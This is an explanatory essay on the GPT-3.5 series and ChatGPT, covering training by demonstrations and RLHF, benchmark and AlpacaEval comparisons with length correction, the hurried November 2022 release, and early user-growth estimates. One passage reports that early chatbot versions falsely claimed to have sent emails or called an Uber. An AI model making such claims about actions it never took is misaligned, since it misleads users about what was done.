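When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, it noted that the API models had been trained on the same human feedback as its research models, but with a "similar but slightly different training method". Scale AI says that text-davinci-002, released that March, was fine-tuned on demonstrations and on answers that people had rated highly, and that only text-davinci-003, released in November, was a true RLHF model. The 85% figure therefore applies to OpenAI's research model, and it's uncertain how well it describes the models that paying customers used.

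The trade press covered the change, including Analytics India Magazine, whose report closely followed OpenAI's own wording. The announcement drew nothing like the public reaction to ChatGPT ten months later, since it concerned the default setting of a product for developers. Anyone with an account could now open the Playground, type a request in ordinary English and usually get a sensible answer, but this did not bring OpenAI a mass audience.

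## The GPT-3.5 models of 2022: how much each one improved

OpenAI built InstructGPT on the 2020 version of GPT-3. In March 2022 it switched to a new base model, code-davinci-002, which it had trained on both text and code. The later models up to ChatGPT descend from code-davinci-002.

| Model | Released | Built on | Training added | Latest training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | March 2022 | New base model | Next-token prediction on text and code | June 2021 |
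| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated answers | June 2021 |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF | June 2021 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat | September 2021 |

The last row is the least certain. OpenAI's documentation described gpt-3.5-turbo as an improvement on text-davinci-003. But the training data for gpt-3.5-turbo ended three months later, and OpenAI charged a tenth of the price for it, so the company may well have changed more than the final stage of training.

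### Confusing names

OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci in alphabetical order from smallest to largest. It later added a prefix for the intended use, "text" or "code", and a version number. The model text-davinci-001 was a fine-tuned GPT-3, but text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned from a different model, even though its name implied that it was the second version of text-davinci-001. The name code-davinci-002 was just as misleading, because it suggested a tool for programmers when the model was the base for the whole series.

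OpenAI first used the name GPT-3.5 in public late in 2022, in an index of its models for researchers. Until then, it had not publicly said that text-davinci-002 was no longer GPT-3. The names remained confusing. In the week of ChatGPT's launch, VentureBeat (2022) described text-davinci-003 in one sentence as both a new member of the GPT-3 family and part of the "GPT-3.5 series". Two months later, in *GPT-3 models*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, a developer named Chris (2023) listed text-davinci-003 as a current GPT-3 model, asked whether it was the newest and best, and complained that "Names are making no sense". A Microsoft moderator answered that it depended on what he wanted to do with the model.

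The training methods were no clearer. Scale AI explained only in November 2022 that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model, so anyone who had credited its good behaviour to RLHF was mistaken. In May 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues still called it a recent revelation, in *AlpacaFarm*, that only text-davinci-003 had used reinforcement learning with PPO. They add that the news led some people to question how much reinforcement learning mattered, because text-davinci-002 already worked very well.

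### Scores on language exercises

Ye and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the series. They tested six models: davinci and text-davinci-001 from the GPT-3 line, and the four in the table above. The tests covered nine kinds of language-understanding task, using 21 datasets, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

Comparing these models shows the effects of OpenAI's changes more or less one at a time. The difference between davinci and code-davinci-002 comes from the new base model, because neither was trained to follow instructions. OpenAI then fine-tuned code-davinci-002 on good answers to make text-davinci-002, and added RLHF to make text-davinci-003.

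Ability did not rise steadily along the series. RLHF left most task scores about the same or lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that it made the models' answers more like a person's but left the models somewhat less able to solve certain tasks. Ouyang and colleagues had measured a similar decline on GPT-3, known as the alignment tax, which suggests that OpenAI had not eliminated the problem by the end of 2022.

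The scores at the start of the series need more care because of davinci's many unusable outputs when the prompt didn't end with the word "Answer". If the marker counts an unusable output as wrong, then

score = u × a,

where u is the share of outputs that contain an answer and a is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a base model answers 40% of the time and is right in 75% of those cases. It scores 30%. A fine-tuned model that is also right 75% of the time, but answers in 98% of cases, scores 73.5%. (These numbers are invented.) The fine-tuned model seems more than twice as good at the exercise, and all of the gain comes from answering the question. A large rise from davinci to a later model can therefore be mostly a rise in u. The later models nearly always answer, so a comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 says more about a.

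Ye and colleagues tested some of the models on samples of only 100 items. If a model would get 70% right in the long run, its score on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, so any score from 61% to 79% would be unsurprising. Two models tested on separate samples of this size would need to differ by about 13 points before anyone could be confident that one was better on that dataset. The average over 21 datasets is more reliable, with a standard error of about one point if every sample had 100 items. It therefore makes sense to trust the finding that scores did not rise steadily, but to put little weight on how the models rank on any single dataset.

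It's also uncertain whether the near tie between text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo would hold for the ChatGPT of November 2022. Nobody can now rerun the tests with larger samples to find out, because OpenAI withdrew all three text-davinci models and the original davinci on 4 January 2024. It recommended replacing davinci with a new model called davinci-002, which used the number 002 in a third sense.

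### Verse, long answers and invented facts

The exercises mostly have short answers that a program can mark, so a model can get much better at writing letters without scoring higher. Most of the improvements that people noticed in text-davinci-003 were of this kind. According to VentureBeat, it handled more complicated instructions and wrote longer pieces of higher quality. Users also found that it could write rhyming verse, which earlier models had seldom managed.

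The longer pieces more likely came from RLHF, since the earlier work on summaries had also produced models that wrote at greater length. The token limit does not explain them, because OpenAI had already doubled it with text-davinci-002, to about 4,000 tokens for prompt and answer together. RLHF may also explain the rhyme. Contractors can easily see whether a poem rhymes, so their rankings would teach the reward model to value it. None of the nine tasks would have shown whether code-davinci-002 could already rhyme when given a prompt with enough good verse in it.

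The evidence that the GPT-3.5 models invented fewer facts is indirect. InstructGPT, an older model, made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tests by Ouyang and colleagues. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it credited RLHF with substantial reductions in untruthful output, but it gave no figure and warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. A real improvement is likely, but its size in text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT is unknown.

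### How often judges preferred ChatGPT

The best evidence for a large step between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT comes from comparisons of whole answers. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test that grew out of AlpacaFarm, each model answers 805 instructions meant to resemble what people ask a chatbot, such as requests for toy suggestions, for help with handwriting and for the causes of the Great Depression. GPT-4 then compares each answer with text-davinci-003's answer to the same instruction, presented in random order, and picks the better one.

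| Model | Preferred to text-davinci-003 | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 15.2% | −1.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | −1.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% (by definition) | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 70.4% | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT | 86.1% | +1.8 |

The last column converts each win rate into a lead in score, using the formula from InstructGPT's reward model in reverse. If a model wins a share p of its comparisons, its lead is log(p / (1 − p)). Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, and the conversion makes steps at different points of the scale comparable.

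On this measure, ChatGPT improved on text-davinci-003 slightly more than text-davinci-003 had improved on text-davinci-001, even though the earlier changes included a new base model and the introduction of RLHF. ChatGPT's improvement therefore doesn't look modest. AlpacaEval's table omits text-davinci-002, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the earlier gain came from the new base model and how much from RLHF. The ChatGPT in the table is very probably a 2023 version, because OpenAI didn't sell the chatbot's model to developers until March of that year.

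There are good reasons not to treat the last column as a measure of ability. By the same calculation, GPT-4 leads ChatGPT by only 1.2, less than ChatGPT's lead over text-davinci-003, even though GPT-4 was judging its own answers. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot from outside OpenAI, scores well above text-davinci-003, but few people would have chosen it for a hard problem.

The results for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from Stanford, are even stranger. *Alpaca* reports a blind comparison in which the model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the two models were roughly equal. In AlpacaEval, Alpaca's win rate against text-davinci-003 was only 26.5%. The two tests used different instructions and judges, and perhaps answers of different lengths, since AlpacaEval's makers note that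 they used longer reference answers than AlpacaFarm had. The AlpacaFarm researchers had trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and reported that it beat text-davinci-003 in 55% of comparisons. In AlpacaEval, their PPO model trained on human rankings had a win rate of 41.2%.

### The effect of length

When two answers in AlpacaEval's validation data differed noticeably in length, GPT-4 picked the longer one 68% of the time. People shared this preference, picking the longer one 64% of the time. AlpacaEval tested GPT-4 as a judge by comparing its choices with the majority view of several people. GPT-4 agreed with the majority in 69% of cases, and an individual person did in 66%. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority in 62%.

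Longer answers can still be better. Someone who asks about the causes of the Great Depression may learn more from four paragraphs than from one sentence. But a model's answers can also get longer just because its style changes, with no gain in knowledge or reasoning.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how far this could go. They asked several models to be as concise as possible, or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the answers with ordinary ones from GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. They also worked out a correction, which models the judge's choice as

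P(judge prefers the tested model) = σ(q + b × tanh(Δ/s) + d).

Here q is the difference in quality between the two models, and Δ is the difference in length between their answers. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. Because tanh levels off at 1, the tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first. The number b measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice in this pairing, and d accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The researchers fit these quantities to the judge's actual choices. They then set Δ to zero and calculate how often the tested model would have won if its answers had been as long as its opponent's.

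| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers | Asked to be brief | No request | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (November 2023 version) | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, corrected for length | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

The correction seems to be an improvement, because it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer.

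Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% without any change to the model. That is a difference in score of 1.8, equal to ChatGPT's lead over text-davinci-003. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a much closer relative of the first ChatGPT, the swing was only 0.6. If length contributed 0.6 to ChatGPT's lead, the judge would still have preferred ChatGPT about 77% of the time at equal length, but if it contributed 1.8, almost none of the lead would remain. These bounds are rough because the two experiments used different judges and opponents, but the 0.6 swing seems the better guide because it comes from the same family of models. If so, ChatGPT's answers really were better to a reader, but by less than AlpacaEval indicates.

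### Where the improvement was

People who call ChatGPT a modest increment are usually comparing it with text-davinci-003, and they appear to be correct for tasks with a right answer. The improvement was larger for everyday requests, but some of it was style. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its human raters often favoured style over factual accuracy, and its instructions may not represent advanced uses.

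How much a model seems to have improved depends at least as much on which earlier model it is compared with as on the measure used. Compared with the GPT-3 of 2020, ChatGPT had a newer base model, a context window twice as long and two further kinds of training. Fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that a base model already has, so the largest gain in ability probably came with code-davinci-002, in March 2022.

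A company that used text-davinci-003 to sort customer reviews into positive and negative had little reason to switch to gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023, except that it cost a tenth as much. But someone who asked for help improving their handwriting would probably have noticed a difference between the two models immediately.

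## ChatGPT: how it was trained and why it was released

OpenAI made ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model with nearly the same procedure it had used for InstructGPT, which began with demonstrations, followed by rankings and then reinforcement learning. The main change was that the data now consisted of conversations.

### Training on conversations

Trainers produced demonstrations by writing whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could draw on replies a language model suggested. OpenAI mixed these conversations with its InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue, presumably by treating each prompt as the user's message and the contractor's answer as the reply.

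The rankings came from real chats between trainers and the bot. OpenAI picked one of the bot's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them. For InstructGPT, the reward model's score r(x, y) had rated an answer y to a single prompt x. For ChatGPT, x had to include everything in the conversation before the chosen message:

x = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

Each u is a user message and each a is a reply from the bot. Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a week in Norway, gets 40 items and types "shorter, and it's July". That message means little on its own. Given the whole exchange, trainers can rank a 12-item list without snow boots above a new 40-item list, and the reward model can learn to score the shorter list higher.

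OpenAI repeated the process several times, probably to keep the reward model's training data close to the chatbot's current answers. John Schulman, who led the project, gives a related reason in Patel's podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He says models have trouble fitting purely human-written answers, however good, so a single round of fine-tuning on them would not have been enough.

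Some improvements took very little data. Early versions of the chatbot would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalls that about 30 examples of an assistant explaining its limits fixed this, even for abilities that the examples didn't mention.

Other habits came from the raters without anyone planning them. In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), an oral history in MIT Technology Review, Jan Leike says that nobody had written in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but raters ranked answers containing it highly. OpenAI also attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers, which fits the effect of length on AlpacaEval scores.

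OpenAI illustrated the difference between ChatGPT and InstructGPT with a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus "was very excited to be here". ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then answered hypothetically that he would be surprised by the skyscrapers and by the people who now think of him as a brutal conqueror.

InstructGPT may well have learned the date of Columbus's death in training too. Conversational training probably changed what counted as a good response. Schulman says completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" was a confusing task for both the model and the people labelling its data. People already had an intuition for how a helpful robot should behave in a chat, so the chat models were more consistent.

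OpenAI chose the Columbus example itself, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT corrected a false premise. OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT loosely, and the weaker answer may have come from a model built on an older base model. In another of OpenAI's samples, ChatGPT asks to see more of a user's broken program before suggesting a fix, but OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that its models usually guess what an ambiguous question means. At launch, OpenAI published no benchmark scores for ChatGPT and no figures for its size or the amount of training data.

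### A side project with lukewarm testers

Schulman had worked on WebGPT, a system from December 2021 that searched the web and wrote answers to questions. He concluded that question answering should take place in a chat, because people want to ask follow-up questions. His team spent most of 2022 on a conversational successor. It could also browse the web, but the team came to care less about browsing because the model could already answer so much without it.

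Altman gives another origin on his blog, where he writes that OpenAI noticed developers enjoyed talking to the model in the Playground and built a demo around that. Both accounts can be true, since one is about the research and the other about the product.

Early testers gave OpenAI little reason to expect the chatbot to be a hit. In April 2023, Schulman told Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and family members had tested it and basically liked it, but no one raved about it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn (*The inside story of ChatGPT*, 2023) that testers weren't sure what to talk to it about.

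The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), based on interviews with four members of the team, reports that ChatGPT had about 50 testers. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, remembered that roughly a tenth of them used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Although the average response was lukewarm, five of the 50 testers used ChatGPT daily and found it hard to stop. OpenAI couldn't have concluded much from five people. Even if the testers had been a random sample of the public, the true share of daily users could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 21%. The test also missed most of the effect of sharing, because a few dozen friends of the staff trying an unreleased product could not fill the internet with screenshots of it.

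Meanwhile, according to Schulman, OpenAI had finished training a better model, GPT-4, in August 2022, and its first fine-tuned versions occasionally gave amazing answers but were unreliable and sometimes unhinged. He says people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. He also told Manke that no one there was very excited about ChatGPT, because it used the weaker model.

Forbes reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot and work on versions for particular fields. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Brockman's remark from the article that "None of us were that enamored by it". Business Insider, summarising the same article, puts the decision around the time that Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August, was becoming popular. GPT-4 became available inside the company at about the same time and may have been part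 of the reason. The specialist chatbots also had problems, partly because OpenAI lacked the right data to train them.

### The reversal in November

According to Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), an OpenAI executive told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some were confused because GPT-4 was nearly ready and the company planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. Roose's sources, unnamed current and former employees, said that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and that OpenAI hoped to collect feedback for improving GPT-4.

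Karen Hao later reported, in The Atlantic with Charlie Warzel and in her book *Empire of AI*, that the rival was Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's leaders had heard a rumour that Anthropic was working on its own chatbot.

People who spoke under their own names emphasized other reasons for the release. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Others had wanted to wait for GPT-4, or for a more polished product, after seeing other companies' chatbots fail. Brockman told Kahn the release was almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American football, after the specialist chatbots had failed.

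These accounts agree that OpenAI decided late and in a hurry, but they differ over the motive. Neither group of sources is fully reliable, because executives have a reason to play down the fear of a competitor and unnamed employees may be repeating what they heard from others.

On 1 October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing something soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI is the company behind Stable Diffusion. Willison quotes the email from the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. It doesn't establish why OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it shows that Altman was thinking about rivals' releases six weeks before the decision. Competition very likely played some part, though the evidence for the rumour about Anthropic is thinner. Kahn also notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time, which the company called a coincidence.

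The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent the two weeks mostly trying to make the chatbot misbehave, to find its weaknesses. OpenAI set no new safety standard for the release. Schulman told Heaven that InstructGPT and similar models were already public, so ChatGPT only had to improve on them in factual accuracy and safety. Limited tests suggested that it was slightly better. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that GPT-3.5 also produced every kind of bad output they found. The people responsible for the release evidently thought they were publishing a small change to an existing system.

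Some doubts remained the night before the launch. On a podcast by OpenAI (2025), two of the company's managers recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions that night and accepted only about five of its answers. The team left out chat history, which became the first feature users asked for.

If OpenAI had kept to its plan, many people would have first talked to a capable chatbot a few months later, using GPT-4. The hurried release therefore probably made the public's introduction to language models less abrupt.

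### What the staff expected

Some OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2023). Many of their colleagues, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch.

The Verge describes a poll on Slack, the company's internal chat service, in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. Somebody suggested a million, and others called that wildly optimistic. The guess of a million conflicts with the pool's reported high of 100,000 if the poll and the pool were the same event, but they may have been separate. In both accounts, the typical guess was at least ten times too low.

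Brockman also made a modest forecast. The night before the launch, he predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times article that the blog New Savanna (2023) quotes. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the reaction. A tenth of a million users would be 100,000, which was the highest bet in the pool.

The staff had sensible reasons for these guesses. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier that year and attracted almost no interest. Fedus knew of many failed attempts at a general-purpose chatbot and thought ChatGPT was unlikely to succeed, although the private test had given him some confidence. Staff had also grown used to the technology. Agarwal said people who work on these models forget how surprising they can be to outsiders.

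Nick Turley, who ran the product, thought on the first day that the dashboard counting users was broken. On the third day he accepted that ChatGPT had gone viral but was sure its popularity would fade. The podcast's host recalled that Altman told staff much the same thing at the Christmas party weeks later.

OpenAI's staff had misjudged how the public would respond to ChatGPT. They had been using the model for months and knew roughly what it could do, so their surprise is good evidence that adoption jumped but hardly any evidence that capability did.

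### The makers' explanations

Heaven interviewed Schulman, Leike, Fedus and Agarwal about three months after the launch. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. It was better at inferring what people wanted, and they could correct it in follow-up messages. Leike agreed, but called the improvement in how it served users "amazing progress".

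Fedus emphasized the training more. OpenAI had added some conversational data and adjusted the process a little. It had not wanted to present this as a big advance, but the conversational data turned out to help a great deal.

Schulman gave Manke three reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was easier to use than models of similar quality that people had tried before. It may also have been slightly above some threshold, in that it made up fewer facts and had a better sense of its own limits. Users also taught one another by sharing what they had done with it.

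All of this is first-hand testimony about how OpenAI built the system. The same people had misjudged how the public would respond to it, and afterward they were still guessing at why it became popular, with Leike admitting that "honestly, we don't understand."

### Which causes had been present before

People usually credit ChatGPT's success to its training in dialogue, its chat interface, free access, the lack of a waiting list and the ease of posting screenshots. If an earlier product had one of these features and failed, that feature can't have been enough by itself, though it may still have been necessary. The table compares ChatGPT with earlier products on the first four features.

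| Product | Trained for conversation | Chat page | Free | Immediate sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on the API, 2020 | No | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-002 on the API, March 2022 | No | No | No | Yes |
| BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot, August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the US |
| text-davinci-003 on the API, 28 November 2022 | No | No | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

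Chatbots had been trained in dialogue before ChatGPT. Google had trained two, Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman describes as very good at chat but better suited to playing a character than to helping someone rewrite code. BlenderBot, which was open to the public, flopped.

Schulman also informally estimated for Patel how much dialogue training had added to ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI had released another instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT (almost certainly text-davinci-003), and that putting a chat interface on it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry, but worse than ChatGPT at factual accuracy and at knowing its limits. By this estimate, the dialogue training made a moderate difference, though people might have given up sooner on a chatbot that made things up more often.

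The chat interface had been tested less thoroughly than it appears from the table. Developers could hold a sort of conversation in the Playground, but they had to set it up themselves. Altman has said that OpenAI expected somebody else to build a good chat product on its API and kept encouraging people to do it, but nobody quite did. The idea may therefore have been less obvious than it looks now. But OpenAI's restrictions on developers had also stood in the way, so the lack of an earlier hit is weak evidence of how the public would have received such a product.

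The trouble of paying would probably have deterred more people than the price. Altman put the computing cost of a conversation at "single-digit cents". At five cents each, 20 conversations would cost a dollar, which few curious people in rich countries would have minded. Many more would have given up if asked for a credit card. BlenderBot was also free, so being free was not enough to make a chatbot popular.

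The absence of a waiting list can't by itself explain ChatGPT's success, since the API had none for a year before ChatGPT and drew no mass audience. But a long queue in December 2022 would surely have slowed ChatGPT's growth, because most people who saw a funny answer online would have lost interest before their turn came.

Screenshots helped ChatGPT spread. Schulman remembers them filling his Twitter feed in the days after the launch, and a New York Times newsletter by Lopez that December, *ChatGPT Is Social Media's Newest Star*, linked to several such posts. *ChatGPT* (2022), a TechCrunch round-up, dates ShareGPT, a browser extension by two outside developers for sharing whole conversations, to a week after the launch. ChatGPT already had a million users by then, so special sharing software can't explain its initial growth. Screenshots of GPT-3's output could not have had the same effect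 in 2020 because readers had to wait for access.

A simple formula shows why these causes depend on one another. Let

R = n × p × q,

where n is the number of people who see one user's posts, p is the share of them who want to try the product, and q is the share of those who get in and start posting themselves. R is then the number of new users that each user brings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that n is 200, p is 2% and q is 50%. R is 2, so each round of new users is twice the size of the last, and ten rounds multiply it about a thousandfold. If a credit card form reduces q to 10%, R falls to 0.4. Each original user then leads to only about 0.7 further users in total, and the spread dies out. Duller answers can do the same, by reducing p from 2% to 0.5%.

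Near R = 1, a small improvement in any of these quantities can decide whether a product spreads or fades. That would explain how ChatGPT could be "slightly above threshold", as Schulman put it, and still do far better than its predecessors. Because the causes multiply, nobody can sensibly assign each one a percentage of the success.

ChatGPT's success also depended on the ability of its underlying model, which the usual list of causes omits. BlenderBot had every feature in the table, but people found little use for it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models were useful, but the API had no free page where anyone could start talking to them. Amjad Masad, a software executive, had ChatGPT debug his code in its first 24 hours, and a food blogger used it to get a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies. OpenAI's customers could probably have got both from text-davinci-002 that summer.

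## The jump in users, attention and spending in the first six months

The claim that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days came at first only from posts by Altman and Brockman. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, saw no strong reason to doubt it, but noted that Altman had a product to promote. The claim now has better support because Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), who had access to OpenAI's usage records from the launch onwards, repeat it in *How People Use ChatGPT*.

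OpenAI's next public count came in November 2023. Until then, everyone relied on outside estimates and leaks.

### Where the 100 million came from

On 1 February 2023, analysts at the investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that the analysts used data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Willison (2023) notes that Similarweb gets some of its information from browser extensions, which can record the sites their users visit.

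The company makes an estimate of this kind by scaling up from a sample. If 2% of the people in the sample open a site during a month, and the company estimates that five billion people use the web, it reports 100 million visitors. If people who install browser extensions are keener on new software than most people, the estimate will be too high unless the company corrects for that.

UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 123 million unique visitors in January, up 116% from December, as Wodecki (2023) reported in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*. This fits the December figure of 57 million that ITIF (2023), a technology think tank in Washington, took from the same research, since 57 × 2.16 is about 123. The well-known figure of 100 million therefore rounds down an estimate of visitors. Some of them may never have had a conversation with ChatGPT, because its servers were often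 overloaded. Wodecki also cites a Similarweb figure of 266 million "total users" since launch. That can't be a count of different people, because the December and January visitors add up to only 180 million even if nobody visited in both months.

Two people with knowledge of the figures gave the New York Times much lower ones. The passage Willison quotes gives ChatGPT more than 30 million users after two months and roughly five million visits a day, which he thought much more reliable than Similarweb's estimate. Different definitions alone can't easily explain the gap, at least for daily use. UBS put the number of different daily visitors in January at about 13 million. Visits should outnumber visitors, since one person can visit several times, yet the insiders' number is less than half as large. Their figures may have been a few weeks old, which would matter a lot for a site whose traffic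 was doubling every month.

In a Pew Research Center survey in March 2023, 14% of American adults said they had tried ChatGPT. That is about 36 million people, more than the insiders' worldwide total of 30 million. The survey doesn't confirm the figure of 100 million for January, because it came several weeks later and people sometimes claim to have used things they have only heard of. But it suggests that 30 million was soon far too low.

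A year after launch, OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users. That figure isn't directly comparable with the UBS one, because a weekly count leaves out people who come only once or twice a month. But if UBS was roughly right, growth must have slowed considerably after January. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

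ChatGPT's first users appear to have been mostly men. Chatterji and colleagues looked at active users whose first names were typically male or female, and found that about 80% had male names in the first few months. By June 2025 that share was 48%. They also found that the earliest users sent somewhat fewer messages over the course of 2023, then more again from late 2024. Nick Turley's early guess that ChatGPT's popularity would fade was therefore partly right about the earliest users, but new users more than replaced the lost activity.

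### Whether the growth was a record

Korzekwa collected figures for other services and found that ChatGPT's growth was not a record. Many news reports had called it one, based on the UBS analysts' statement that "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". The table shows his numbers and adds Threads, a social network that Meta launched in July 2023, using Reuters' *Meta's Twitter rival Threads surges to 100 million users faster than ChatGPT* (2023).

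| Service | Launch | Days to 1 million | Days to 10 million | Days to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2004 | 331 | 950 | 1,608 |
| Twitter | 2006 | 670 | 955 | 1,903 |
| Instagram | 2010 | 61 | 362 | 854 |
| Pokémon GO | 2016 | Unknown | 7 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 4 | Unknown | 61 |
| Threads | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 |

Korzekwa interpolated some of these figures, and he counted four days to ChatGPT's first million users, where OpenAI counts five. The Pokémon GO row also shows downloads, which usually exceed monthly users, and the Threads row shows sign-ups. But Pokémon GO reached 100 million in less than half the time ChatGPT took, and the difference in counting seems unlikely to explain all of that. ChatGPT's first week wasn't a record either, since Instagram's Android version passed a million within a day of its release in 2012.

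Pokémon GO and Threads had advantages that ChatGPT lacked. Korzekwa found months of publicity before Pokémon GO's release, but no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch. Threads let people sign in with their existing Instagram accounts. Among services that began with no audience and no advertising, ChatGPT may well have been the fastest to gain users.

Apps had also been spreading faster for years. Korzekwa plotted each service's users as a share of everyone with internet access and found that later services still generally grew faster at first. He suggests that social networks make it easier to share new apps. Facebook's growth in 2004 was therefore an outdated basis for predicting ChatGPT's.

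### Measuring the adoption jump

In June 2022, Altman wrote on Twitter that GPT-3 had taken "~24 months" to get a million sign-ups (quoted in Thompson, 2022, *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*). ChatGPT took five days, making it about 146 times faster.

The Decoder reported Altman's figures for two more products that summer. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers built on an OpenAI model, took six months, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, took two and a half.

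| Product | Time to a million sign-ups | How many times faster ChatGPT was |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 24 months | 146 |
| GitHub Copilot | 6 months | 37 |
| DALL-E 2 | 2.5 months | 15 |

Each of the three earlier products had reached a million users sooner than the one before, with the time falling by an average factor of about three. Extending that pattern in the summer of 2022 would have led someone to expect OpenAI's next hit to take about 25 days. ChatGPT took a fifth of that time. Three products are weak evidence of a trend, but this forecast could have been made at the time, and ChatGPT's growth is far less surprising compared with it than with GPT-3 alone.

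A sign-up also meant something different for each product. The factor of 146 compares a free web page with a paid tool for developers. The GPT-3 API still had only tens of thousands of developers in November 2021, so most of its million sign-ups must have been people who joined late, never got in or never used it. DALL-E 2 was in a limited test when it passed a million sign-ups, and many of those people were presumably waiting for access. People who signed up for ChatGPT could use it immediately.

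Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour in March 2025, 120 times faster than at its launch, after OpenAI added a feature that could draw in the style of the Japanese film-maker Hayao Miyazaki. Hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT by then and could show the pictures to their friends, so the speed is a poor measure of how large an advance the feature was.

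Converting the jump into years of earlier progress makes the choice of trend matter even more. Going from N₀ users to N₁ takes

(N₁ − N₀) / r years on a straight line that gains r users a year, and

log(N₁/N₀) / log k years on an exponential trend that multiplies users by k every year.

Take N₀ as GPT-3's million sign-ups and N₁ as the 100 million from UBS.

| Assumed earlier trend | Years to go from 1 million to 100 million |
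|---|---|
| Half a million more each year | 198 |
| Doubling each year | 6.6 |
| Ten times as many each year | 2 |

GPT-3 had a million users after two years. If growth continued in a straight line at that average rate, reaching 100 million would take about 200 years. But if 10,000 people signed up almost at once, which is plausible given an early waiting list in the tens of thousands, the number of users grew a hundredfold in two years, or tenfold a year. At that pace, the API would have reached 100 million users in the middle of 2024. ChatGPT reached that number in January 2023, about a year and a half earlier.

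The jump would have taken two centuries if growth had continued linearly from GPT-3's first two years, or a year and a half if it had continued exponentially. The exponential seems the better choice for a product that spreads by word of mouth, but it can't hold for long. Two more years of tenfold annual growth would take 100 million users to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive.

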